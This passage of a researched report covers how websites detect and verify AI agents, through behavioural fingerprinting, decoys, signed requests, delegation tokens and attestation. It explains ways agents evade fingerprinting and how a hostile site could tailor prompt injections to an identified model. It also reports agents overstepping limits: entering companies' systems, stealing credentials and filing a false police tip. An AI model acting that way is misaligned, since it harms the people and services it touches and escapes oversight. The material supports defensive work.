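Timing was the strongest clue, especially how long a model waited before its first action and how much its pauses varied. The classifier might therefore have been recognising the servers the models ran on. To check, the researchers ran three open models on two serving programs. A classifier trained on data from one program still reached a macro-F1 of 0.83 to 0.84 on the other. They didn't vary the graphics processors or the servers' location, either of which could change the timing. More capable models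 were no easier or harder to identify than weaker ones.

The classifier did not transfer from one harness to another. The researchers repeated the test with six models in both Midscene.js and Browser Use. When the classifier was trained and tested on the same harness, its macro-F1 was about 0.80 to 0.83. When it was trained on one and tested on the other, the score fell to between 0.10 and 0.21, where guessing gives about 0.17. Midscene.js gives a model only screenshots, while Browser Use also supplies the page's text, so the same model may act differently in each. Training on both harnesses raised the score to between 0.74 and 0.81.

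An agent's writing may depend less on its harness than its clicks do. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services that make an attacking agent write something, such as a note explaining a change, before it receives supposedly valuable credentials. Some decoys also request the model's name while setting up the connection. The researchers compared the wording with samples from known models. In tests on harnesses or kinds of task missing from the training data, this comparison and the names the agents gave together identified the right one of 15 models about 90% of the time.

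Pasquini and colleagues identified harnesses separately, by testing how they carry out actions. For example, a decoy can delay its reply to see how long the harness waits before giving up. Fixed rules based on such tests identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs. However, all of this requires the agent to find the decoy and engage with it, which most visitors to an ordinary website would have no reason to do.

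### New agents, new sites and new versions

The main scores come from tests in which every visitor belonged to a group in the classifier's training data. To imitate the arrival of a new model, Lugoloobi and colleagues left one model at a time out of that data and measured how well the classifier could separate its sessions from those of the other models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most models scored above 0.6, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.84 on one set of tasks. Seed-2.0-Lite scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets, although it had been one of the easiest models to identify when it was in the training data. A website therefore can't assume that the classifier will flag a new model as unfamiliar.

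Changing the task also lowered the scores. When Wang and colleagues trained on two of their three tasks and tested on the third, the F1 score based on behaviour alone fell from nearly 1 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser traits kept it at 0.93 or higher, but those traits came from the same machines in training and testing. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on one set of Wikipedia questions and tested on another, the score fell from 0.75 to 0.41 in one direction. Training on Wikipedia and testing on Amazon gave 0.30.

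A site's operators would therefore have to collect sessions on their own pages from every combination of model and harness they want to identify. Retraining the classifier took Lugoloobi and colleagues about three seconds, but gathering all their sessions took about three days and $2,890 in fees to model providers.

The same product name may refer to different software in different studies. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, the TLS handshake alone identified ChatGPT agent perfectly. Kang and colleagues ran ChatGPT agent on the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, and the handshake gave an F1 of only 0.46. Their agent also typed individual characters and moved the pointer between clicks, while the one Wang and colleagues tested pasted text and made the pointer jump. A detection rule based on either study could miss the agent in the other.

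Wang and colleagues saw ChatGPT agent's browser fingerprint change while they were collecting data. Neither they nor Kang and colleagues trained a classifier on one version of an agent and tested it on a later one, so it is unknown how quickly the scores decline as developers release updates.

### Small groups of people

The human comparison groups are too small to support claims of near-perfect detection. Wang and colleagues set aside a fifth of their data for testing, which would include about 109 of the 546 student sessions. If a classifier makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 109 sessions, that is nearly 3%, and the uncertainty is larger because each student contributed several sessions. For the 30 people in Kang and colleagues' experiment, the limit is about 10%.

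These people were also unlike the general public. Wang and colleagues recruited undergraduates. Kang and colleagues had everyone use a researcher's laptop to protect participants' privacy, so the "human" group's network traits are those of one machine. The 40 human visits in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* came from its own researchers, who used two Linux laptops. None of these groups shows how often a classifier would flag someone who uses a screen reader or a password manager.

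Real traffic also contains a different mix of visitors, which affects how many of a detector's flags are correct. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* applied its classifier to four months of uninvited visits to its decoy sites and found no clear match with any of the six agents. The researchers had expected this, since most of the visitors were crawlers and scanners, but it means the 99.3% result has not been confirmed outside the experiment.

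### Agents that change their behaviour

An agent's operator can make the agent harder to recognise, for instance by adding random pauses between its actions. When Lugoloobi and colleagues did this, the score of a classifier trained on ordinary sessions fell sharply. Retraining the classifier on sessions with pauses largely restored its score, because the new version relied more on where the agents clicked and which keys they used.

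They also told four models to follow a fixed procedure for shopping, such as starting with one short search and checking the results in order. Macro-F1 dropped from 0.92 to 0.44, then rose to 0.96 after retraining. These recoveries depended on labelled examples of the disguised sessions, which a website would not have for an attacker's private set-up.

Software that imitates a person's mouse and keyboard input has evaded some detectors but not others. Choudhary and colleagues replayed real people's pointer movements through Playwright, and their detectors caught every session because the automation tool left out other signals that a physical mouse produces. But *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) found that FP-Agent's published classifier, which flagged unmodified automated browsers, classified sessions as human once their input was lifelike enough. The classifiers relied on different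 features, so success against one kind of imitation is little evidence of success against another.

Agents may find it harder to disguise how they write than to lie about their names. When Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give a false name, the names became useless as evidence, but the models' writing still helped to identify them.

### How fingerprinting can be used against agents

A hostile website can run the same script as an honest one, and Lugoloobi and colleagues present their work mainly as a warning about this. Models differ in which planted instructions they will follow, so a page that identifies the visiting model could show it only the text most likely to hijack it, and show everyone else normal content. Someone who checked the page with a different model would see nothing wrong. The page could also make an expensive model reason at length, which would increase the user's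 bill. The agent gets no direct sign that the page is identifying it.

The researchers measured identification but didn't carry out these attacks, so they didn't test how much a fingerprint would improve an attacker's chances. Short visits offer some protection, since macro-F1 averaged 0.27 after ten recorded events and 0.56 after 50, and took about 100 to reach 0.72.

Attackers can also tolerate more mistakes than defenders can. A shop that blocks the wrong visitor loses a customer, while an attacker who guesses the wrong model has usually wasted only one attempt. Scores of around 0.75 are too low to be the only grounds for blocking a visitor, but they could still help an attacker. Developers who want to protect their users therefore have a reason to make agents behave more alike, which would also make it harder for honest websites to tell the agents apart.

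## Checking who an agent says it is: signed requests

Many operators want websites to recognise their agents, because sites are more likely to admit agents they can identify. Checking an agent's claimed identity is also simpler than inferring it from mouse movements, but an impostor can make the same claim.

### Names, address lists and robots.txt

The user-agent string, the oldest form of self-identification, is easy to forge and also causes problems for honest agents. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that an agent using Chromium may have to call itself Chromium for pages to display properly, even when its operator wants sites to tell it apart from other visitors.

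Some operators publish the IP addresses their bots use. An address is better evidence than the name a bot gives, because it is hard to exchange data with a website from somebody else's address. But the address of a rented cloud machine may pass to another customer. Meunier and Major add that dedicated addresses are expensive and may come with a bad reputation from earlier use. An address list also can't expose an operator who sends some requests from unlisted addresses.

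A website uses a robots.txt file to set out which crawlers may visit which pages. The rules work only if a crawler fetches the file, finds the rules for its name and follows them. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, notes that the standard for these files describes the rules as "not a form of access authorization". Operators also disagree about when the rules apply. According to TinyFish, OpenAI holds that they don't cover pages an agent fetches at a user's request.

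### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

Corral, Singhal and colleagues at Cloudflare, which sells tools for blocking bots, accused the AI search company Perplexity of ignoring robots.txt and disguising its crawlers (*Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, August 2025). They reported that Perplexity first visited sites under its declared names, and that when a site blocked those names, it sent another crawler with the user-agent string of Chrome on a Mac, using several networks and addresses outside its published list. Cloudflare counted 3 to 6 million undeclared requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million declared ones, and removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

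Corral and colleagues also set up new websites that no search engine had indexed and barred all bots from them in robots.txt. When they asked Perplexity about these websites, it still described the sites' content.

Perplexity rejected the accusation in a blog post. It argued that its assistant is the user's agent, not a crawler, because it fetches pages when a user's question requires them. It also said that Cloudflare had mistaken millions of requests from Browserbase, the cloud-browser company, for Perplexity's own.

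The test on new websites can't settle the first argument, since the researchers were users asking questions. But even if robots.txt doesn't apply to such visits, that wouldn't justify posing as an ordinary Chrome browser after being blocked. The second argument, if correct, would explain the disguised traffic. Cloudflare had identified the crawler through machine learning and network traits, so outsiders had to trust either Cloudflare's classifier or Perplexity's denial. Signed requests would have let Perplexity prove which visits were its own, but not that the unsigned ones came from someone else.

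### How an agent signs a request

Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, is a method for attaching a digital signature to a web request. It builds on the HTTP Message Signatures standard (RFC 9421), which defines how to sign chosen parts of a request. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google wrote the current draft.

The signature depends on a pair of keys. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Only someone with the private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the public key. If someone changes a signed part of the request afterwards, the check fails.

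Suppose that an agent from a company at agent.example asks a town library's website for its May events. With the punctuation simplified and the codes shortened, the request looks like this:

```
GET /events/may
Host: library.example
Signature-Agent: agent.example
Signature-Input: signed parts = method, host, path, Signature-Agent
                 created = 10:00:00
                 expires = 10:01:00
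                 keyid = ba3e64
                 tag = web-bot-auth
Signature: k7Qx9...
```

The first two lines are an ordinary request for a page. GET is the method, meaning that the agent wants to read something and not submit it. The other lines let the library check who sent the request:

1. Before the visit, the company puts its public key in a key directory, a short file at a fixed location on agent.example.
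2. The agent's software combines the signed parts, the two times, the tag and the key's identifier into one text. It signs this text with the private key and adds the result to the request.
3. The library's server reads the Signature-Agent line and fetches the directory over an encrypted connection, which confirms that the file really comes from agent.example. It saves a copy for later visits.
4. The server picks the key that matches the identifier, rebuilds the text from the request it received, and checks the signature and the expiry time.

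A CDN in front of the website can do the library's share of this work.

An impostor could write "agent.example" in its own request, but the library wouldn't find the impostor's key in the real company's directory. This protection fails if the server keeps every key it has fetched in one pool. The impostor could then publish a key on its own domain, get the library to save it, and use it to sign a request in the real company's name. Meunier and Major therefore require the server to store each key with the address it came from.

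Sometimes a site cannot complete the check, for instance because the operator's directory is offline. Meunier and Major recommend recording such a request as "unverified", separately from "verified" and "invalid", and treating that status as one signal among several. A site that treated unverified requests as forgeries would shut out every agent of an honest operator whose server had crashed.

### Copying and replay

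Someone who copies a valid signature can try to send it again. Encryption hides the request from most eavesdroppers, but the signature may still leak from a proxy or a log. The parts of the request that were signed determine what a thief can do with the signature.

Every signature must cover the name of the receiving site, so a thief can't use one made for the library on a bank's website. The signature in the library example also covers the method and the path, so a thief could use it only to request the May events page again, and only for one minute. The draft doesn't require operators to cover the method or path. If a signature covers only the site's name and the Signature-Agent line, a thief can attach it to any request to that site, including a form submission, until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, which is a long time for a stolen one to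 remain useful.

Even a signature over the method and path leaves the request body unprotected. The body holds what a visitor enters in a form, such as the name and date on a room reservation. To protect it, the agent has to add a hash of the body and sign that too. This step is optional in the draft because most automated requests only fetch pages, and agents would have to hold the whole body in memory to hash it before sending.

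A site can also stop replays by requiring each signature to include a nonce, a random value that may be used only once. The site records the nonces it has seen and refuses repeats. All its servers have to share this record, or a thief could send a copied request to a different server.

A stolen private key is more serious, because the thief can sign new requests. Web Bot Auth has no way to cancel a key immediately. The operator can remove the key from its directory, but each site keeps accepting the key until the site's saved copy of the directory expires. The sample directory in the draft allows sites to keep a copy for a day.

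### What a valid signature establishes

A valid signature shows that someone used a key listed at a particular address to sign certain parts of a request. As Meunier and Major state, it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. Proving authorisation requires a separate mechanism.

Anyone can register a domain, publish a key and start signing, and an operator whose domain is blocked can register another. A site therefore learns very little from a signature the first time it sees the domain. Signatures become useful once the site has some history with the domain, because it can then recognise the same party and limit or block it. The domain stays the same when the operator changes keys, so the operator keeps its reputation, good or bad.

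Signatures can also show a website that a request came through an intermediary. A request can carry more than one signature, so when an agent works through a remote browser, the agent can sign the request first, and the browser company can then sign both the request and the agent's signature. The website can then tell that the browser company forwarded a request signed by the agent, which it couldn't tell from the IP address. It still can't tell whether the agent authorized the browser company to act for it.

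### Standards and adoption in late 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on Web Bot Auth. Under its charter, the group was due to submit its authentication standard for approval in April 2026 and its operational guidance in August. Meunier and Major's draft only became a working-group document on 1 September. The draft is unfinished, and some deployed agents still send an earlier form of the Signature-Agent line.

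OpenAI signs ChatGPT agent's requests, and Browserbase signs those of agents that use its cloud browsers. Cloudflare (2025) announced in October that Visa was using the same method in a protocol for shopping agents, that Mastercard was adding it to its Agent Pay service, and that American Express was also working with Cloudflare on it. A merchant could then distinguish an approved shopping agent from a bot that had copied its name.

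Cloudflare checks the signatures for websites on its network, and Amazon's web firewall, AWS WAF, can also check them. Lee describes a separate Cloudflare category, "signed agents", for agents that take instructions from end users and whose platform signs their requests.

Cloudflare no longer relies on identity alone to decide which bots to trust. *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (Cloudflare, October 2026) introduced ongoing checks on whether verified bots obey robots.txt and slow down after receiving error 429 ("too many requests"). These checks can catch an operator whose behaviour worsens after it joins the verified list. They are less suited to catching an agent that makes a few well-behaved requests and then submits a form with false information.

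### Blocking one account behind a shared agent

A site that blocks an agent service's signature because of one abusive customer also blocks all the others.

Cloudflare's Hashed User ID, introduced in March 2026, offers a way around this. Lee explains in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* that Cloudflare uses a cryptographic hash to turn the username a visitor enters on a site's login page into a code. The same username always gives the same code on that site but a different one elsewhere, and Cloudflare doesn't store the username. The site can see each account's activity and write a rule that blocks a single code.

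Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (November 2026) describes new controls for personal agents, which run in the cloud and act for individual users. According to Rijo, Cloudflare's customers can now see which of these agents visit, block some of them only on pages with ads, and use the Hashed User ID to take action against one person's account. If one reader's agent keeps opening strangers' bookings, the library could block that reader's account and still admit other readers who use the same service.

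The code comes from the site's own login, so the agent doesn't have to sign anything or cooperate. But a visitor who never logs in has no code, and a blocked user can open another account. Cloudflare tries to make opening another account harder by flagging throwaway email addresses at sign-up. If an attacker has hijacked someone's agent, blocking the account stops the activity but also blocks the victim.

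Agents also make some warning signs harder to interpret. Lee's example is an account used from New York, London and San Francisco within five minutes. That once suggested a stolen password, but a customer in London with an agent on an American server could legitimately produce a similar pattern.

Few sites can use the feature so far. Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection* lists it as optional and in early access for large customers who pay for bot management. Cloudflare's longer-term plan is a coalition called Trusted Agent Delegation, which would propose open standards for agents to prove whom they act for. Rijo notes that Cloudflare had not named the coalition's members.

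### What a missing signature is worth

As more agents sign their requests, a site may want to treat unsigned requests as suspect. Whether this is reasonable depends on how many legitimate agents sign.

Suppose 10,000 agents visit a site, 5% of them misbehave, and none of those 500 sign their requests. If 20% of the 9,500 legitimate agents sign, the other 7,600 remain unsigned. The misbehaving share of unsigned agents is then 500 out of 8,100, or about 6%. In general, if *m* is the misbehaving share of all agents and *s* is the share of legitimate agents that sign, the misbehaving share of unsigned agents is *m* / (*m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *s*)).

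| Legitimate agents that sign | Unsigned legitimate agents | Unsigned misbehaving agents | Misbehaving share of unsigned agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |
| 20% | 7,600 | 500 | 6% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 500 | 10% |
| 90% | 950 | 500 | 34% |
| 99% | 95 | 500 | 84% |

At 20% adoption, a missing signature is almost no evidence of misbehaviour, since it raises the probability only from 5% to 6%. At 90% adoption, it is a good reason to look more closely, but a site that blocked every unsigned agent would still turn away nearly two legitimate agents for each misbehaving one.

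The table also applies only if the site already knows which visitors are agents. People's browsers don't sign their requests either, so a site that can't tell agents from people has a much larger unsigned group, made up mostly of people. Meunier and Major write that a site can infer nothing about the sender from a missing signature, not even whether it is automated. That rule is sensible while few agents sign, but it would be too strict if nearly all legitimate agents signed and the site could identify agents by other means.

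The assumption that misbehaving agents never sign their requests is the weakest part of the calculation. Agents from well-known developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have entered other organisations' systems, and a customer or a hijacker can misuse an agent that signs its requests.

Suppose instead that half of the misbehaving agents sign, along with 90% of the legitimate ones. The misbehaving share of unsigned agents drops from 34% to 21% (250 out of 1,200). The other 250 misbehaving agents make up about 3% of the 8,800 signed agents. A site that admitted every signed agent without further checks would let in half of the agents it wanted to stop. If misbehaving agents signed as often as legitimate ones, 5% of both signed and unsigned agents would misbehave, and a signature would not help predict harm, though it would still give the site an address to block or complain to.

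### Who decides which signatures count

Anyone can sign requests, so sites need to decide whose signatures to trust, and many leave this to the company that carries their traffic. A writer for the website Agent Community supports the signing protocol but objects to how Cloudflare applies it. Operators have to apply for a place on Cloudflare's list and meet its conditions, so the company that carries agents' traffic to much of the web also decides which agents to trust. The writer thinks this helps Cloudflare's business but harms the open web.

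Defenders of Web Bot Auth can reply that the protocol itself needs no central list. An operator can publish a key without anyone's permission, and a site can check it without a prior agreement. The IETF draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes a format for lists of key directories, which would let organisations other than Cloudflare publish lists for sites to choose from. The working group's charter also commits it to avoiding "architectural bottlenecks".

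This answers the objection to the protocol better than the objection to Cloudflare. Many small sites probably never change Cloudflare's default bot settings. Being free to publish a key does little for an agent's developer if those sites then refuse the agent. A choice of lists would help only if site owners used it, or if the large networks accepted other organisations' lists.

### Privacy and anonymous alternatives

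A signature makes it easier to link an agent's visits. If every user had a separate key, websites could use it to follow that person from site to site, even after they cleared their cookies. Meunier and Major therefore advise operators to use keys that represent a company or service, not an individual. This hides each user among the operator's other customers, but it again makes it hard to find one abusive user behind a shared agent.

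Some researchers want to remove the operator's identity as well. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that lets a site admit wanted bots and limit how many requests they make, without tying any request to a specific sender. Cloudflare is developing a related system with the makers of Chrome, Firefox and Edge, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*. A website that knows a visitor well would issue anonymous tokens, which the visitor's browser could present to other sites as evidence that it belongs to a person or an authorised bot.

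Anonymous tokens suit a site that only wants to keep its traffic manageable, but they would be less help to a site that found an agent in its customer database and wanted to know whom to contact. No single scheme is likely to serve both purposes equally well, so a site might accept anonymous tokens for reading public pages and require a signature before an agent can submit anything.

### The burden on small developers and websites

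A developer who wants to sign requests has to protect a private key, keep a directory online and replace keys from time to time. The IETF charter says that new authentication methods can add work for both bots and websites. Meunier and Major argue that signing is still simpler than the existing alternatives, such as buying dedicated IP addresses or agreeing on a separate password with every website.

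Small developers can also pay a company such as Browserbase to sign their agents' requests. Websites then see that company's identity and may hold one customer's abuse against all the others. Browserbase acknowledges that its signature, like a passport, is only as useful as the number of places that accept it. As long as few sites check signatures, a small developer gains little from signing.

To check an unfamiliar signature, a website must fetch a file from an address chosen by a stranger. An attacker could point it to an enormous file, or to a private machine inside the website's network. Meunier and Major advise limiting file size and download time, and blocking private addresses. A small site that lacks the staff to build these protections will probably leave the checking, and the choice of whom to trust, to a company like Cloudflare, which can build them once for all its customers.

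## Proving who authorised an agent and what software it runs

The town library can learn from a valid signature whose key signed a request, but not which customer sent the agent, what that customer allowed it to do, or which model is choosing its actions. Researchers and companies have proposed several ways to provide the missing information. An agent identifier attaches a record to each running agent. Delegation is a checkable statement that a person or organisation authorised an agent to do certain things. Attestation is cryptographic evidence from hardware of which software a machine is running.

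### An identifier for each running agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently if their users gave them different instructions or an attacker has hijacked one, so an identifier for the whole model would not be enough to trace an incident to the instance involved.

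The ID would combine a unique string with information about the instance. The paper tentatively suggests including the system card (the developer's description of the system and its tests), a link to a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this instance or were created by it. In high-stakes settings, the ID could also identify the user. The operator would issue the ID, and the agent would send it with every request.

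Suppose an agent malfunctions and starts spamming several discussion forums. Each forum can block the agent's IP address or cancel its access token, but this doesn't protect the other forums. If the agent carries an ID, all the forums can report the same ID to the operator, which can then find the instance and shut it down. When one agent divides a scam among several others, investigators could follow links between their IDs back to the first agent. A user could break this trail by copying text from one session into a new one by hand.

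Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose certificates and a system for reporting incidents. They expect reports from affected parties to be especially useful when people run agents on their own machines, where no company monitors them. But they note that a party dealing with an anonymous agent may have little to report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature.

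A certificate might state which tools an agent can use or how closely a person supervises it. The certificate's value depends on who issues it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. An earlier study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without.

An attacker who runs an agent at home has little reason to want an ID for it, and no operator to issue one. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests a free service that would issue IDs to people who run their own agents, but services could learn little about a holder from an ID that anyone can get. The paper recommends limited trials of IDs, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people. It also advises services to keep admitting agents without IDs, perhaps with tighter limits on their requests.

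### A purchase with signed permission

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a service to check that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person permitted the action. In one example, a user could give a flight-booking agent a card number and tell it to keep to a budget, but then only the model's reliability would protect the user's money.

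Suppose that Maria wants her agent to buy a return ticket to Lisbon for no more than £200. Under this design, the purchase would work as follows:

1. Maria logs in to an identity provider, a company such as Google that confirms its users' identities to other websites. The provider issues a user token, which is a signed statement about who she is.
2. Maria, or the company that supplies her agent, registers the agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, which contains a unique identifier and can describe its abilities and limits.
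3. Maria signs a delegation token. It includes hashes of the other two tokens, which tie it to her and to this agent. It permits one return flight from this airline, for up to £200, until six o'clock today.
4. The agent finds a ticket and presents all three tokens. The airline checks the signatures, confirms that the delegation token matches the other two, and makes sure that it hasn't expired and that Maria hasn't withdrawn it.
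5. The airline compares the order with the limits. It sells the agent a £180 ticket and charges the card stored in Maria's account. It would refuse to sell a £240 ticket, whatever reason the agent gave.

The airline enforces the budget, so a planted instruction to overspend would fail even if the agent followed it. But this only works if the airline applies the limits, and South and colleagues list this reliance on other parties among the design's weaknesses.

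Ordinary software can enforce a rule that a folder is read-only, but it can't easily judge whether an agent has kept to the task of drafting a financial report. South and colleagues therefore recommend basing permissions on resources, such as folders, accounts and websites. A language model could translate the user's plain-language wishes into rules for the user to approve. They leave testing this to future work, and warn that users may miss errors in the rules and that attackers may trick the model into writing rules that allow too much.

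Asking the user to approve each unusual action also has drawbacks. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency, warns that people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" without thinking. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending login prompts until the victim accepts one.

### Login standards, card payments and NIST

South and colleagues built their design on OAuth and OpenID Connect, two standards that many websites already use. OAuth lets a person give one service limited access to an account on another without sharing a password. For example, a calendar app can use it to read an itinerary from an airline. OpenID Connect adds the user token.

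These standards suit agents poorly. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, OAuth is designed for cases where a person is present to give consent and permission passes directly from one program to one service. Developers who use OAuth unchanged end up letting the agent reuse the person's token or giving it a broad, permanent key. The service then can't tell whether the person or the agent acted.

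*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposes that the request for access name the agent, so that the user approves that specific agent and the resulting token records the delegation. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes standard fields for an agent's identity, delegation chain and attestation. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) gives guidance on applying existing standards to agents.

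*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes a method called Cross-App Access. Suppose an employee's agent needs files from another program, and both the agent's program and the other one use the employer's identity provider for logins. The agent's program gets a signed grant from the provider and exchanges it for an access token at the other program, which still decides what to allow. The employer can control the connection, and the employee doesn't have to approve it separately. This works only if both programs already trust the same provider, so it suits workplaces better than public websites visited by strangers' agents.

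Card networks are working on the narrower problem of purchases. In the Visa and Mastercard schemes that use Web Bot Auth, agents register with a payment network, as Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* explains. A shop also needs to know whether the customer approved the purchase.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers the customer's approval of an agent's purchases. *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026) reports that a new version lets an agent make purchases while the user is away, such as buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale, under instructions the user authorised in advance. Google and Mastercard also introduced a companion standard, Verifiable Intent, to provide accountability for such purchases. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is using both as starting points for its own payment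 specifications (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

NIST's work on agent identity began with a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It covers how organisations could identify their agents, limit their access and link their actions to the people who authorised them. The initial project focuses on agents inside businesses and leaves out "external agents from untrusted sources", the ones public websites most need help with. *Back to the Future* acknowledges that consumers' agents are harder to deal with because businesses have little control over their identities.

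Most of this work was unfinished in late 2026. The latest status of NIST's work is on two web pages. One is *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"), from NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge of the project. The other is the listing for a November talk by Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) describes where the card networks' work stood in September.

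| Work | Source | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-App Access | Parecki and colleagues | Draft of the IETF's OAuth working group, dated 21 May 2026; not a finished standard |
| OAuth extension for agents acting for users | Thilina and Dissanayaka | Individual draft, last revised in August 2025 and now expired |
| Guidance on applying existing standards | Kasselman and colleagues | An IETF working group adopted it and replaced it with a new draft by September 2026 |
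| OpenID Connect for Agents | Nagabhushanaradhya | One author's proposal, from September 2025 |
| Visa's and Mastercard's schemes | Sataua | Both networks were still developing agent purchases in September 2026, and many shoppers were wary of them |
| AP2 and Verifiable Intent | FIDO Alliance | A working group is developing specifications from them |
| Login credentials for consumers' agents | NIST | The FIDO Alliance's work is in its early phases |
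| NIST's agent identity project | NCCoE and Galluzzo | Over 600 responses to the concept paper; NIST has published a summary and plans a demonstration |

### Remote attestation step by step

A token doesn't show which program is using it. An operator could register an agent with one model and later switch to a cheaper one, or a thief could copy the agent's token into different software. Remote attestation lets a machine prove to a distant party which software it has loaded. If Maria's airline required it, the check would have four steps:

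1. Protected hardware: the agent runs on a machine whose processor or security chip holds a private key that ordinary software can't read. The manufacturer vouches for this key with a certificate.
2. Measurement: as the machine loads the agent's software, a protected component calculates a hash of it. Any change to the software changes the hash. The measurement could cover the harness and the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
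3. Signed report: the airline sends a random value. The hardware puts this value and the hash into a report and signs it. The random value stops the operator from reusing an old report.
4. Verification: the airline uses the manufacturer's certificate to check that the signature came from genuine hardware. It then compares the hash with a list of software it accepts.

The report also has to include the key that protects the agent's connection to the airline. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could get a report from an approved machine and send the requests from another.

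A valid report is good evidence that a genuine machine loaded this exact software, but it doesn't show that the agent's next action will be acceptable. The same model and harness can buy a plane ticket or open strangers' bookings, depending on the user's instructions and the pages the agent reads. Anthropic's models entered real companies' systems while running in Anthropic's own test set-up, so a report confirming that the software was unaltered would not have warned those companies.

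A website also can't interpret a hash unless someone it trusts has published which software the hash belongs to. Commercial developers update their products often and keep their weights secret, so websites would depend on the developers' own lists. Many agents run in a browser on an ordinary laptop, which may have no suitable way to produce a signed report of the hash. An attacker who extracts the hardware's key can also sign false reports.

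Booth and colleagues are considering a related method for use inside organisations. A system called SPIFFE gives each running program a cryptographic identity after its companion software, SPIRE, has checked the program. An outside website could accept these identities only if it trusted the organisation that runs the system.

### Theft, overreach and relays

Three cases show where these proposals would help a receiving party and where they would fail.

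| Proposal | Stolen credential | Authorised agent that oversteps | Agent behind a relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | A thief who can copy the ID may pass as the victim's agent | Several sites can report the same agent to its operator | Works only if the relay passes on the ID |
| Delegation token | Narrow limits reduce the damage | Stops actions outside the limits, but not harmful ones within them | Every link in the chain has to preserve the permission |
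| Payment credential | Spending limits can reduce the loss | Can stop a purchase the customer didn't authorise, but not other misbehaviour | Covers only the payment |
| Remote attestation | Can expose a token used by different software | Doesn't help if the software is unaltered | May describe the relay's machine instead of the agent's |

Anyone who obtains an ordinary access token can use it, and NIST warns that people often leave tokens unprotected in logs and settings files. A standard called DPoP ties each token to a private key, which a program must prove it holds whenever it uses the token. A thief who finds only the token can't use it, although one who controls the program's machine may be able to use both the token and the key.

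An intruding agent that steals a person's password or a service's key, as happened at Hugging Face in July 2026, can log in without revealing that it is an agent. A delegation system prevents this only if the receiving party stops accepting ordinary passwords and keys on their own. Stolen agent IDs can lead to false accusations against their owners, so *IDs for AI Systems* advises investigators not to rely on an ID alone.

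An agent can do harm without exceeding its formal limits. Maria's agent might buy a £180 non-refundable ticket for the wrong day and still pass every check. South and colleagues explain that under the law of agency, a person can be responsible for what their representative reasonably appeared to have authority to do. In a dispute, the signed delegation token could help by giving Maria and the airline a record of what she had actually authorised.

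Tight limits may not hold either, since NIST warns that an agent may exploit a vulnerability or find forgotten credentials that give it more access. Delegation also gives little protection to services open to everyone. Claude, for example, needed no permission when it submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police, because their form accepted tips from the public. An agent ID could at least have shown the police whom to contact.

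Agents that act through a relay are even harder to verify. Even if the agents that scanned the United Nations trade-statistics API had carried IDs and delegation tokens, the API would have received those credentials only if the relay had passed them on. The United Nations could require a token with every request, but it would then turn away anonymous readers of public statistics.

*AI Identity* found that even honest intermediaries lack a production-ready standard that lets every service in a chain of agents trace the authorisation back to the original person. Transaction Tokens, a specification under development, would carry the permission along the chain and help to narrow it at each step. Rijo reports that Cloudflare wants users and websites to keep the same responsibilities to each other when an agent comes between them, but this principle still needs a technical standard to support it.

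*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace agents that carry no credentials. An investigator puts distinctive content, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the agent's provider searches its records for that content. In tests on real agents, simple canaries based on particular words worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them, and canaries based on meaning survived paraphrasing. The method could in principle work through a relay, because the relay has to return the page's content for the agent to use it. The method can't trace an agent whose provider keeps no records or refuses to search them.

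### Privacy and anonymity

The library has a good reason to ask who sent an agent that opened twelve strangers' bookings, but much less reason to identify a reader whose agent looked up a book about divorce. If agents always carried IDs, the library could record who sent the agent in both cases.

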